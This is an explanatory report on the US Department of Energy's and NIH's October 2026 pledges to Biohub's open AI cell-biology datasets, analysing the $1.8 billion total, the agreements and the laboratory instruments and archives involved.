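# The US Department of Energy and NIH commitments to Biohub's AI biology datasets

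## What the Energy Department and NIH promised on October 7, 2026

On October 7, 2026, the nonprofit research organization Biohub announced that the US Department of Energy (DOE) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) had joined its effort to build open datasets for AI models of living cells. Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs (a drug discovery company) and Meta joined on the same day. Biohub valued all the contributions together at $1.8 billion. The terms are in its accompanying release, *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026). DOE's share is more than $500 million over five years, and NIH's consists mostly of existing data.

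Priscilla Chan, a physician, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, founded and fund Biohub. Meta is now a corporate partner but does not own it. 杨 (2026), in *Biohub牵头打造AI制药数据基建，规模增至18亿美元*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, describes Biohub as independent but notes that some of its AI technology and staff came from Meta. In April 2026 Biohub started the Virtual Biology Initiative, a five-year program to produce open data for predictive models of cells, and put $500 million of its own money into it. The October announcement expanded that program.

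The DOE partner is the Office of Science, which pays for the department's basic research and runs most of its large scientific facilities. Its deputy director for science programs, Kung (2023), told Congress that the office exists to deliver discoveries and "major scientific tools" that serve the country's energy, economic and security goals, a list that does not include medicine. The office's biology program, Biological and Environmental Research (BER), works largely on plants, microbes and bioenergy, according to the Department of Energy's *Biological and Environmental Research Program* (2022). NIH, the government's medical research agency, is the more obvious partner for a project about human disease. It has 27 institutes and centers and is part of the Department of Health and Human Services. DOE brings instruments and computers that NIH mostly lacks.

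### One gene switched off

The Virtual Biology Initiative aims to build a "virtual cell", an AI model that predicts how a cell will respond to a change such as a drug or an altered gene. A small made-up experiment shows what such a model would have to do and what data it would need.

Suppose a biologist grows human liver cells and switches off one gene, gene A, in half of them. Cells copy their active genes into RNA, so counting a gene's RNA copies gives a rough measure of how active it is. The biologist counts the copies of every gene in both groups of cells. Gene B averages 40 copies in the untouched cells and 10 in the altered ones, while gene C rises from 5 to 20. Most of the other 20,000 or so genes barely change.

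The resulting record (the cell type, the gene switched off, and the counts with and without the change) is a piece of perturbation data. The untouched half of the dish is as important as the altered half, since without it nobody could tell whether gene B's count fell because gene A was off or because the incubator ran warm that week. A catalog of undisturbed cells, however large, records what cells look like but not what they do when something changes.

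Training on many such records adjusts the model until the counts it predicts are close to those that laboratories measured. Researchers then test the model by having it predict the effect of switching off a gene in liver cells, a case missing from its training data, and comparing the prediction with the results of a real experiment. If such predictions were accurate enough, scientists could try thousands of changes on a computer and test only the promising ones in the lab. This is what Alex Rives, Biohub's head of science, means by doing experiments digitally.

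Now suppose a second laboratory does the same with gene D. Someone can train one model on both sets of results only if the laboratories used the same gene identifiers, counted RNA in comparable ways, labeled the control cells, and discarded dead or damaged cells by similar rules. Data that meet such conditions are "AI-ready". Federal documents since the fall of 2026 use "SI-ready" instead, because the Trump administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence". The American Institute of Physics' science policy digest *THE WEEK OF OCT 12, 2026* (2026) listed the change among that week's news. The new name covers all AI, whether or not its abilities exceed the human level.

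Biohub wanted governments involved because of the scale of the experiments. Switching off every human gene, one at a time, in one type of cell takes about 20,000 experiments. Switching them off in pairs takes about 200 million, and varying the cell type, drug or dose would multiply that number. A model is attractive because nobody will measure every combination, but it still needs a decent sample to learn from. Rives told Reuters, in a story KSL published as *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push*, that current datasets cover hundreds of millions of cells and that an accurate model will need billions and eventually trillions. Rives expects a first dataset in about a year.

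### DOE "will invest", NIH "will coordinate"

Biohub wrote that DOE "will invest more than $500 million over five years" in computation, modeling and laboratory measurements. Later in the same release, Biohub wrote that DOE would contribute "fundamental cell research", under which it listed data collection, AI analytics, measurement and imaging, modeling, and computation. The work is to use the DOE national laboratories' exascale supercomputers (machines capable of a billion billion calculations a second), X-ray and neutron scattering, electron microscopes that image frozen cells and molecules, and automated laboratories.

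The money comes through the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led federal program for applying AI to science. The program aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, heads the program and supplied a statement for Biohub's release. He spoke of combining DOE's computing, measurement and modeling "assets" with Biohub's AI models, tools and data. He also named two DOE facilities that outside researchers can apply to use, the Joint Genome Institute and the Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory. He did not mention a sum of money.

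Gil's emphasis on assets matters because some or all of the $500 million might be time on machines that DOE already runs and staffs, rather than payment for new experiments. Supercomputer time may be what a group with data but no computer needs, but it would not add new measurements as a grant for perturbation experiments would. The description in Biohub's release covers both kinds of contribution, and DOE does not seem to have explained publicly how it priced them or in what proportion it will provide them. Spread evenly over five years, the pledge comes to a little over $100 million a year. Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time, so the pledge exceeds what DOE can legally commit today.

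Biohub wrote in its release that NIH "will coordinate the contribution of relevant datasets, repositories, and knowledge bases", which it described as the product of more than $500 million in "prior federal investment aligned to this initiative". Biohub said it would work with NIH to standardize them for training models. NIH (2026) published its own release that morning, titled *NIH joins effort to build SI-ready data*. The two releases clearly share a draft, since both include the same statements from Rives and from Nicole Kleinstreuer, the NIH deputy director who oversees programs that cut across its institutes. One long sentence about NIH's repositories is also nearly identical in both, except that Biohub wrote "AI-ready" and NIH wrote "SI-ready".

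Biohub's and NIH's releases share so much text that the differences between them are probably deliberate. The largest is that NIH's release contains no dollar figure for past or future spending. A smaller difference is in which data they cover. Biohub wrote that it and NIH would standardize "these datasets", meaning the whole $500 million collection, while NIH wrote that it would coordinate with Biohub to help standardize "appropriate datasets". NIH releases some human data only to approved researchers, under conditions that protect the people it came from, so it has good reason not to promise everything. It is also unclear who will do the standardizing. In KSL's Reuters story Biohub does it, whereas both releases describe a joint job. The job could be a large one, and it is unclear who will pay for it.

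NIH described its role using the verbs "coordinate", "bring together" and "help", none of which commits it to a new experiment. But it said its part of the Genesis Mission, the Bio Genesis Mission, would bring together "research programs" as well as existing datasets. Some of those programs are still producing data, and their future output could be added to the shared resource. Those data would be new, but the money would come from budgets that exist for other reasons, and NIH attached no amount to them.

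NIH's $500 million is roughly what taxpayers spent to produce the data, not a price for the data or an estimate of what NIH will spend to prepare them. Biohub calls it "federal investment", so other agencies may have paid for part. The figure also depends on which projects were counted. The word "aligned" implies that someone selected them, and the selection must have been fairly narrow, since NIH spends tens of billions of dollars a year. Biohub identified the sources by type: repositories that NIH's National Library of Medicine catalogs, the National Center for Biotechnology Information, and programs of the Common Fund, an NIH budget line for work that spans its institutes. There seems to be no public list of the datasets behind the figure.

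NIH's part can still be useful. If a dataset cost $50 million but models can't use it, cleaning it up may be cheaper than starting over. But the value of the cleanup depends on how much of the collection turns out to be suitable, and the original cost is not much of a guide to that.

### Adding up the $1.8 billion

The total is a sum of four parts, in millions of dollars:

500 (Biohub) + 500 (DOE) + 500 (NIH) + 300 (the three companies) = 1,800

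| Contributor | Amount ($ million) | What the amount counts | Future spending? | New in October 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biohub | 500 | New measurement technology (400) and research outside Biohub (100) | Yes | No, pledged in April |
| DOE | More than 500 | Five years of measurement, modeling and computation | Yes | Yes |
| NIH | More than 500 | The past cost of existing data | No | No |
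| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta | 300 | Technologies and datasets for the Virtual Biology Initiative | Yes | Yes |

Two of the four figures are minimums, so the true total is somewhat above $1.8 billion, which may explain the "nearly $2 billion" in Biohub's headline. The headline uses the verb "commits", while the body of the release describes the partners as "investing" $1.8 billion in "funding, data, computation, and new measurement technology". The body's wording is more accurate because it includes data.

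The sum mixes money that people will spend with money that they spent years ago. 杨 made the point the next day, telling readers that the $1.8 billion was not all new cash. Without NIH's part, about $1,300 million looks forward. Biohub's $500 million dates from April, when it launched the initiative, so about $800 million was new in October: DOE's 500 and the companies' 300. (Biohub may have spent some of its share between April and October, which would make the forward-looking figure a bit smaller.)

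The announcement has federal agencies supplying $1,000 million of the $1,800 million, or 56 percent. But they supply only $500 million of the $1,300 million still to come, or 38 percent, and all of it is from DOE. That $500 million is also five eighths of the money that was new in October. Without DOE, the announcement would have consisted of three companies adding $300 million to a philanthropic project and NIH offering to help organize existing data.

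In return for their money, the companies get exclusive access to the data they fund for a year before it becomes available to everyone else (Constantin, 2026, *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push*). Several other organizations joined without a contribution that counts toward the total. Nvidia is to provide computing infrastructure, software and expertise. Renaissance Philanthropy is helping to raise more money for data, and research institutes including the Allen, the Broad and the Wellcome Sanger are to help develop the scientific strategy.

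Some of the coverage was confused about what the $1.8 billion total included. Constantin opened by writing that Biohub, DOE and NIH were putting in $1.8 billion and that the companies were "joining" with $300 million, which a reader could easily add up to $2.1 billion. A box of key points above the KSL article, which the site disclosed it had written with help from language models, was further off, saying that the government and technology firms were investing $1.8 billion "in Biohub". The Reuters story below the box, written by a person, correctly described the $1.8 billion as the total investment in the effort.

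Biohub and DOE announced DOE's pledge to the Biohub effort in October, but the money may not add to what DOE would have spent on cell biology anyway. In July, the president's science adviser had already announced more than $5 billion in commitments from more than 15 federal agencies to the same program, the Genesis Mission, in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The October announcement does not make clear whether DOE's pledge is part of its share of that sum or an addition to it.

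### What the partners signed

Biohub wrote that it had "partnered" with the Office of Science and NIH, but "partnered" has no particular legal meaning. EcoPortal's *El DOE articula esfuerzos con laboratorios nacionales para producir modelos predictivos*, a Spanish-language news article of October 8, 2026, reports that DOE confirmed it had signed a memorandum of understanding with NIH and Biohub on the day of the announcement. This appears to be the only account of a signed document.

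The memorandum EcoPortal reported quite likely exists, but EcoPortal's account of its financial terms is less trustworthy. EcoPortal quoted a DOE statement about joining the national laboratories' expertise with philanthropic and scientific leadership. The wording resembles Gil's remarks in Biohub's release but does not match them, which suggests that EcoPortal was working from a separate DOE text. However, EcoPortal wrote that DOE would disburse its $500 million to build computing infrastructure, while Biohub also listed measurement and modeling. EcoPortal also assigned all of Biohub's own $500 million to measurement technology, though a fifth of that money is for research outside Biohub.

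A memorandum of understanding, in which organizations record what they intend to do together, would be an ordinary choice. It does not usually commit money by itself. In August 2026 NIST, the federal standards agency, signed one with the Office of Science for NIST's part in the Genesis Mission. In NASA's *Nonreimbursable Memorandum of Understanding* (2023), BER and NASA's biological and physical sciences division agreed to cooperate on data about microbes. "Nonreimbursable" means that each side pays its own costs. DOE can therefore sign a memorandum on shared biological data without paying its partner, but the terms with Biohub may differ because it is a private organization, not a federal agency.

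As of early December 2026, the memorandum does not appear to be public, and there appears to be no public DOE press release about the partnership, call for proposals tied to it, or breakdown of the $500 million by laboratory or year. NIH's release is public, but it is an announcement rather than an agreement.

DOE's other announcements that week were more specific. On October 8, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) listed 12 awards worth $159 million in total, with the institution leading each project. The University of California San Diego leads one that will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold, and the University of Washington leads one on designing enzymes. The same day, in *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (2026), the Office of Science named four laboratories that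 will build systems for automated experiments, the program that pays for them, and the solicitation they had answered. The pledge to the Biohub effort is more than three times the size of the $159 million batch, but the public does not know who will do the work or what it will be.

When DOE described these awards, it did not connect any of them to Biohub. It called the RNA and enzyme projects Genesis Mission awards and the robotics projects tools for its own facilities. RNA structures, enzymes and automated laboratories are all close to what Biohub listed, though, and DOE could later decide to count work like this toward the $500 million. That would make the pledge easier to meet, but the pledge would add less.

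The wording of the October 7 release suggests that no federal money will go to Biohub. Biohub wrote that the companies are investing "in the Virtual Biology Initiative", its own program, but that DOE is investing "toward the international effort" to build an open resource. The instruments on DOE's list are in DOE's laboratories. Rives also told Reuters that the government-funded work would run in parallel with the commercially funded work and carry none of the companies' restrictions on access. Most likely, DOE will spend its $500 million on its own laboratories and on researchers it selects, and the results will join Biohub's in a common collection. The only evidence to the contrary is an EcoPortal article that mentions a disbursement, but it does not name Biohub as the recipient. To pay Biohub, DOE would normally need to award it a grant or sign a contract or cooperative agreement with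 it, and the department has not announced any of these.

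## The 1980s to 2025: how the Energy Department came to measure and model cells

DOE's interest in biology goes back to the atomic bomb. After the Second World War, Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for studying what radiation does to living things, and DOE took over that research in 1977, along with most of the commission's laboratories. In the 1980s, geneticists still didn't know whether the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had passed extra mutations on to their children. Every child has a few dozen mutations that neither parent carries, scattered among billions of DNA letters. To detect a modest rise in that number, geneticists would have had to read most of the genome in many families, but they could then read only a few hundred letters at a time.

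In December 1984, geneticists at a meeting that DOE cosponsored in Alta, Utah, concluded that no existing method could settle the question. Charles DeLisi, who ran the DOE office that later became BER, decided that someone should read a whole human genome, and in 1986 he began organizing a project to do it. DOE was suited to the work because its national laboratories had computers and engineers used to large projects, and Los Alamos already housed GenBank, the public DNA database that NIH now runs. NIH joined, and the two agencies formally began the Human Genome Project in 1990. In 1997 DOE combined the sequencing groups of three laboratories into the Joint Genome Institute, which sequenced chromosomes 5, 16 and 19, about a tenth of the genome.

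After the project ended in 2003, DOE turned the institute toward plants and microbes, which mattered for biofuels and for cleaning up contaminated weapons sites. *Biological and Environmental Research (BER)*, a set of slides by BER's director, Koch (2026), traces the program's path from the human genome through plant and microbial sequencing to genome engineering. The program's budget request for fiscal year 2027, DOE Office of Science's *Biological and Environmental Research*, states its focus as "non-biomedical microorganisms, plants, and ecosystems". BER still does a little of its original work. In fiscal 2026 it is paying for experiments on low doses of radiation, to produce training data for AI models of their effects.

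BER runs two of the facilities that Darío Gil named in October, the Joint Genome Institute and the Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory (EMSL). Other Office of Science programs run the X-ray sources, neutron sources and supercomputers. These serve researchers from every field and have much more experience with human biology than the two BER facilities.

### Sequencers and mass spectrometers

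Researchers send the Joint Genome Institute samples of DNA or RNA, and its machines read them in short fragments. Software then assembles the DNA fragments into a genome. For RNA, it counts how many fragments came from each gene, as in the liver-cell example. The institute also makes DNA to order and measures metabolites, small molecules such as sugars. It had about 2,600 users in fiscal 2025 and cost $96 million to run.

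A typical experiment on single cells needs about 20,000 fragments of RNA per cell. For a billion cells, the low end of what Alex Rives thinks an accurate model will require, that makes

1,000,000,000 × 20,000 = 20 trillion fragments.

The fastest commercial sequencers read about 50 billion fragments in a two-day run, so the job would take 400 runs, or a little over two years on one machine. A center with several machines could finish in months if it had funding for the chemicals. Many centers own such machines, so sequencing capacity is not the institute's most distinctive contribution.

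The institute's archive may be useful for modeling human proteins, because they have relatives in distant species and a model can learn from those relatives which parts of a protein tolerate change. Rives led the team that built ESM3, a 2024 protein model trained partly on the institute's unrestricted sequences. BER is now reorganizing the archive, together with data from EMSL and other sources, into an open "AI Biodata Network". The collection needs this work, as institute researchers had to draw on more than 200 publications to assemble one dataset on about 2,000 fungi, according to the DOE Office of Science.

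EMSL, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington State, measures the proteins and metabolites in cells. RNA counts predict protein levels imperfectly, and proteins carry out most of a cell's functions. EMSL's staff cut a sample's proteins into pieces, and a mass spectrometer gives the pieces an electric charge and sorts them by their ratio of mass to charge. Software matches the results to known proteins and estimates how much of each the sample contained. One instrument can identify thousands of proteins in a good sample, but it handles only tens to hundreds of samples a day, while a sequencing experiment can cover many thousands of cells at once. A cell model could use these slower measurements to learn which changes in RNA lead to changes in proteins and metabolites.

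The measurements would be most useful if they came from the same samples. DOE already makes this possible through FICUS, a program begun in 2014 in which outside scientists can submit joint proposals to several facilities. The Joint Genome Institute (2026) requires each proposal in the latest round to use at least two. A team could therefore have the RNA from a batch of cells sequenced in Berkeley and the proteins from the same batch measured at EMSL.

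### X-rays and neutrons

At a beamline, scientists place a sample in an intense beam from a particle accelerator or a reactor. For X-ray crystallography, the sample is a crystal of one purified protein. X-rays scatter off its atoms onto a detector, and software calculates each atom's position from the pattern. Recording the pattern can take a minute or less, but growing the crystal may take weeks, and some proteins never form one. Berkeley Lab, a DOE laboratory, helped develop Phenix, a program that determines protein structures from X-ray and electron microscope data. Many drug and biotechnology companies use it, according to the lab's newsletter *Message from Carol* (2025).

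X-ray crystallography has a better record of producing data for AI than anything else in the pledge. Brookhaven, now a DOE laboratory, opened the Protein Data Bank in 1971 as a public collection of protein structures, and BER still helps fund it, along with NIH and the National Science Foundation. Researchers determined most of its structures using X-ray sources, many of them DOE's. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, on about 170,000 of these structures.

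It would be risky to expect cell modeling to follow the same path as protein structure prediction. A protein's shape depends mostly on its sequence, and each entry in the Protein Data Bank records both. A cell's response to a drug also depends on the cell's type, history and neighbors, which a protein structure doesn't record. A cell model could use crystallography only for narrower purposes, such as identifying which proteins can bind to one another and where a drug attaches.

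Some X-ray instruments do image whole cells. At Berkeley Lab's Advanced Light Source, researchers can freeze a cell, rotate it in a beam of low-energy X-rays and reconstruct it in three dimensions in about ten minutes, without slicing it. The images show detail down to about 50 nanometers (millionths of a millimeter), fine enough to show the nucleus and the mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy, but too coarse for single proteins. A model trained on images of altered and unaltered cells could learn how the parts of a cell grow, shrink or move after a change.

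Neutrons are more specialized. They scatter much differently from ordinary hydrogen than from deuterium, its heavier form, so researchers can make one component of a sample stand out or nearly disappear by replacing its hydrogen with deuterium. Bio-SANS, a neutron beamline at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee, uses this contrast to measure the average size, shape and spacing of structures from about one nanometer to a few hundred. A measurement takes minutes to hours and produces a curve, from which researchers infer a shape. They could use the results to test a model's description of a membrane or a protein complex, but neutrons seem unlikely to supply training data on the scale Biohub has in mind.

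The beamlines also have a data problem, because each facility developed its own formats. Two Genesis Mission projects are meant to help. SYNAPS-I will build AI models that work on images from seven X-ray and neutron facilities, according to Berkeley Lab. LAMBDA will create one data framework for all the structural biology and imaging resources that BER supports, according to Argonne, another DOE laboratory.

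### Slicing a frozen cell

Cryo-electron microscopy uses electrons to image frozen samples. In its most common form, the sample is a purified protein, and software averages pictures of many thousands of copies into one structure. Cryo-electron tomography images molecules in place inside a cell, so it can show which proteins touch and how they are arranged.

1. Freeze. Researchers grow cells on a metal grid a few millimeters wide and plunge it into very cold liquid ethane. The water hardens so fast that it forms a glass instead of ice crystals, which would damage the cells.
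2. Thin. Electrons can pass through only a few hundred nanometers of material, and most human cells are several thousand nanometers thick. A beam of ions shaves away the cell from above and below, leaving a slice about 150 nanometers thick.
3. Tilt. The microscope turns the slice from −60 to +60 degrees in steps of 3 degrees, which gives 41 viewing angles.
4. Image. The microscope takes a brief exposure at each angle. Electrons damage the sample, so the operator has to spread a limited dose over all 41 images, and each one comes out very noisy.
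5. Reconstruct. Software aligns the images and combines them into a three-dimensional volume called a tomogram, much as a hospital CT scanner does. Because the slice can't turn through a full 180 degrees, a third of the views are missing and objects look stretched in one direction.
6. Identify. Software searches the tomogram for known shapes, or for patterns that people have labeled in other tomograms. Where it finds many copies of a molecule, it can average them to recover finer detail.

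The method resolves what Biohub calls "near-atomic detail inside the cell" only for the minority of molecules present in enough copies to average.

Some rough arithmetic, with round figures typical of a modern microscope, shows how little of a cell each tomogram covers. A camera 4,096 pixels wide, at 0.2 nanometers per pixel, sees a square about 0.8 micrometers across (a micrometer is 1,000 nanometers). The slice is 0.15 micrometers thick, so the volume in view is

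0.8 × 0.8 × 0.15 ≈ 0.1 cubic micrometers.

A human cell might occupy 2,000 cubic micrometers, or 20,000 times as much.

A fast microscope can record a full set of tilts in about five minutes, or perhaps 200 sets a day allowing for lost time. The camera takes about ten frames at each angle so that software can correct for movement. Each set contains 41 angles × 10 frames × 17 million pixels, or about 7 gigabytes before compression, so a day's sets come to about 1.4 terabytes. In 250 days the microscope would produce 50,000 tomograms and 350 terabytes of data. The tomograms would cover 5,000 cubic micrometers, the volume of two and a half cells.

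Making slices and identifying molecules, though, usually limit the work more than the microscope does. If each slice has room for ten sets of tilts, the microscope needs 20 good slices a day. An automated ion-beam machine takes about an hour to make one, and slices crack or pick up frost on the way to the microscope, so a single machine can barely keep up. Identifying molecules is harder still. Software fairly reliably finds ribosomes, the large, abundant structures that build proteins. But most proteins are much smaller and packed tightly against others, and software still struggles to tell them apart without expert-labeled examples. More ion-beam machines and more labeled tomograms would therefore probably help more than extra microscope time from DOE.

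Before the October pledge, DOE proposed in its fiscal 2027 request to cut BER's imaging and structural biology activity from $47.0 million to $33.5 million and concentrate on quantum sensors.

### What a supercomputer adds

Frontier, at Oak Ridge, was the world's first exascale supercomputer and has more than 37,000 graphics processors. Researchers use it to train models and run simulations. In 2024 a team led by Arvind Ramanathan of Argonne used Frontier and four other supercomputers to design proteins. The team trained a language model on proteins and used it to find synthetic versions of the enzyme malate dehydrogenase that kept its essential structure and binding areas, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which runs Frontier.

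Training a cell model looks manageable on such a machine. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations for each of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each item of data. Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters and learns from a billion cells, with counts for 2,000 active genes in each:

6 × 10¹⁰ × (10⁹ × 2,000) = 1.2 × 10²³ operations.

At a tenth of an exascale machine's rated speed, or 10¹⁷ operations a second, one pass through the data would take 1.2 million seconds, about two weeks. Researchers would need many trial runs, and one pass through a trillion cells would take a thousand times longer. Even so, a lack of good data would limit a model of this size before a lack of computing did. Google and Meta own far more AI computing than DOE does. DOE's machines matter more to university scientists, who can apply for time on them and could rarely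 afford as much computing elsewhere.

DOE has more experience with simulation than most partners, but simulation can't replace cell experiments. A simulation of moving atoms advances about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) at a time, so simulating one hour of a cell's life would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ steps, each covering trillions of atoms. Such simulations can show how a drug binds to a protein, but not what a liver cell does over an hour.

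DOE-funded biologists have also worked on a coarser kind of model, which lists a cell's chemical reactions and how fast each one goes. These models are limited because nobody has measured most of the speeds. The Center for Bioenergy Innovation, one of BER's research centers, built CatPred, a program that estimates them from the sequences and structures of enzymes. Researchers can trace how a model built this way produces a prediction, which they can't do with a model trained only on RNA counts. However, the reaction-based model covers metabolism much better than it covers how genes switch on and off.

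### OPAL and the choice of the next experiment

In an autonomous laboratory, robots carry out experiments and software chooses the next ones. DOE's best-known example is Berkeley Lab's A-Lab, a materials science laboratory. *LAP* (2026), a proposal for a common language between AI agents and instruments, recounts that A-Lab made 36 of 57 target compounds in 17 days of unattended work. Chemists outside the project later argued that the lab's software had misread some of its X-ray patterns, so the count may be too high.

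The Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories (OPAL) is DOE's attempt to do this for biology. DOE selected it in December 2025 in a $320 million round of AI awards that included some programs planned earlier (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, 2025). OPAL's budget does not appear to be public. The DOE Office of Science listed 31 entries under an $87 million heading, including one for each of OPAL's four laboratories, but did not give separate amounts. There is no reason to assume that DOE split the money evenly, but an even split would give OPAL about $11 million.

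Of the four laboratories, Berkeley Lab is building models that link microbes' genes to what the genes do. Argonne is training models of protein structure and connecting them to humanoid robots that will make and test new proteins, according to its *Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories*. Oak Ridge grows and photographs plants in an automated laboratory. PNNL grows and measures microbes and is building AI agents that translate raw data from different instruments into a form other agents can use.

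PNNL has the most complete set of robots, the Anaerobic Microbial Phenotyping Platform (AMP2), which measures the observable traits, or phenotypes, of microbes grown without oxygen. Energy Secretary Chris Wright commissioned AMP2 on December 4, 2025, and it began work in January. SynBioBeta's *Biomanufacturing Scale Up* reports that Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company, built it from 14 robotic carts and 18 instruments inside an oxygen-free chamber. The robots grow microbes under different conditions and record their growth rate, the temperature and acidity that suit them, and how long they keep making a useful compound, according to Rickey's *Department of Energy, PNNL Partner to Power the Nation's Bioeconomy*.

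Suppose a model runs such a platform and has learned from how a microbe grew under 50 combinations of temperature and acidity. For each untried combination, the model predicts a growth rate and estimates how far off the prediction might be. One common rule is to add the two numbers and test the combination with the highest sum.

| Untried combination | Predicted growth (doublings per hour) | Uncertainty | Sum |
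| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The software picks B. A has the best prediction, but that prediction is already fairly certain, while B could turn out to be much better. The robots prepare B, grow the microbe and measure 0.38 doublings per hour. This result changes the model's predictions for similar combinations, and the software now picks A. Biologists call this cycle design, build, test and learn, and an autonomous laboratory can repeat it overnight.

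The rule can include more than speed. Chris Oehmen (2026), a technical lead for the project at PNNL, gave the example of a microbe that grows fastest under conditions so exact that a small disturbance would spoil them. A scientist working alone might accept those conditions, but an AI agent with access to more data could look for growth that is both fast and stable. In the example above, that would mean lowering a combination's score if neighboring combinations did badly.

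The rule would have to change to produce training data for a virtual cell. A laboratory that wants fast growth has little reason to try C, which will probably grow slowly. But C is also where the model's predictions are least certain, so a laboratory should try it first if the goal is to learn how the microbe behaves in general. Robots left to optimize would collect a lot of data on conditions that work and very little on the rest, and a model trained on that data would be weak at predicting failure or harm. Drug developers care a great deal about harm. OPAL's targets so far are practical, mainly better bioproducts and the recovery of critical minerals, so its existing data may well have this slant.

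OPAL's published results are early. Oak Ridge connected Frontier to its plant laboratory and cut the time to analyze plant images from 168 hours to less than a minute, according to ORNL's *Transforming biodesign for the nation's energy and security*. With a week's delay, the plants would have kept growing before anyone knew what to change. AI agents now monitor the experiments and recommend adjustments while they are running, though people apparently still make the decisions. At PNNL, AMP2 identified biological pathways important for recovering minerals in its first two months, according to PNNL's *Decoding the Language of Plants and Microbes Using AI* (2026). PNNL did not name the pathways or say how much more mineral the microbes could recover.

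Progress may be slow. Paramvir Dehal of Berkeley Lab (2026) said that biology has fewer datasets than other fields and that its datasets are "highly variable and often organized very differently". Robots could reduce this variability because they fill every container the same way. But they need exact instructions, and an AI agent can write a protocol that reads well but tests something slightly different from what the biologist wanted. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) describes the handoff from a biologist's intention to a physical experiment as "fragile", and its benchmark suggests a gap between current AI agents and truly autonomous laboratory work.

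### From microbes to human cells

The supercomputers can process human data with no changes except added security for private records. Crystallographers routinely study human proteins with X-rays, often to develop drugs. The Advanced Light Source can image whole human cells, and cryo-electron tomography also works on human cells. SLAC, a DOE laboratory in California, houses cryo-electron microscopy centers that NIH set up for outside researchers, so the two agencies already share such instruments.

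To study human cells, the department's labs would need to change their mission more than their sequencers and mass spectrometers. RNA from a liver cell has the same chemistry as RNA from a fungus. PNNL scientists have measured proteins in very small samples of human cells since at least 2018, when they reported finding about 1,500 proteins in samples of around ten cells. But the Joint Genome Institute and EMSL choose projects for their value to energy and the environment, and their staff and software are set up for plants, soils and microbes. They would also have to follow consent and privacy rules for human samples.

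The autonomous laboratories would need the most adapting for human cells. AMP2 keeps out oxygen, which human cells need to survive. Human cells also need a steady 37 degrees Celsius, and many grow only when attached to a surface. Many bacteria divide in under an hour, but human cells in a dish typically take about a day, so each experimental cycle would take days. DOE could reuse the control software and the data translation, and Ginkgo's carts are modular and also used by drug developers. DOE could order a version for human cells, though it does not seem to have announced one.

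AMP2's much larger successor, the Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability (M2PC), is also for microbes. DOE broke ground on the $122 million extension to EMSL on October 20, 2026, less than two weeks after the Biohub announcement. It will have more than 100 connected instruments. EMSL's *Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability (M2PC)* gives fiscal 2029 as the start date for outside users. The budget request puts formal completion in the last months of 2031, just after the five-year Biohub pledge would end if it began in October 2026.

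M2PC must be able to handle at least 500 culturing experiments a week, and DOE hopes for 2,000. A human-cell version that matched those rates and switched off one gene per experiment would take 10 to 40 weeks to get through the roughly 20,000 human genes in one type of cell. Testing all 200 million pairs of genes would take about 1,900 years at the higher rate. Biologists can go faster by mixing thousands of differently altered cells in one dish and sorting out the results by sequencing, which needs few robots. For the next few years, the quickest arrangement is probably for Biohub or NIH-funded laboratories to grow and alter the human cells and send frozen cells or extracts to DOE's instruments.

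## Up to 2025: NIH's public data on cells, and what it takes to train a model on it

NIH already has a large stock of data on human cells, which DOE's laboratories mostly lack. Much of it came from scientists who wanted to answer one question and publish the answer, not to train a model. The data are therefore varied, and two datasets on the same kind of cell are often incompatible.

### GEO and the Sequence Read Archive

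The National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), a division of NIH's National Library of Medicine, runs the two archives most useful for cell models. One is the Gene Expression Omnibus (GEO), which collects measurements of gene activity. *GEO uploader*, a paper on software for sending data to the archive, reports that GEO holds 8 million samples from more than 250,000 studies. A sample may be a piece of tumor measured as a whole or a dish of cells measured one by one, so the total number of cells is unknown.

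GEO stores the finished count tables and sample descriptions. The raw sequence fragments go into a separate archive, the Sequence Read Archive (SRA), according to *Big data and deep learning for RNA biology*. Anyone who doubts a published table can recount from the fragments, although for some human data only approved researchers can do this, because the fragments may contain enough of a donor's DNA sequence to identify the person.

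*NCBI GEO*, a paper by the archive's staff, says that scientists usually deposit data because journals and funders require it. They upload their files, generate codes that show whether a file changed in transit, and fill in a spreadsheet linking each file to a sample. GEO recommends allowing two weeks for this, and an error at any stage means starting again. But a spreadsheet can pass and still be of little use to other scientists, because depositors describe much of the experiment in their own words. A depositor who writes "treated" without naming the dose has still met the journal's requirement.

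NCBI has begun to fix part of the problem for a small share of the archive. It now computes gene counts consistently for thousands of RNA-sequencing studies, according to an abstract by the GEO team reproduced in Database Commons.

NIH does not seem to publish what either archive costs. The whole National Library of Medicine has a budget of about $500 million a year, which also pays for PubMed, the index of medical papers. That budget does not cover the experiments that filled the archives, which cost far more.

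### The Common Fund's programs

The Common Fund supports a program for ten years at most, and it often pays for data that many fields can use. Seven of its programs are close to what Biohub wants.

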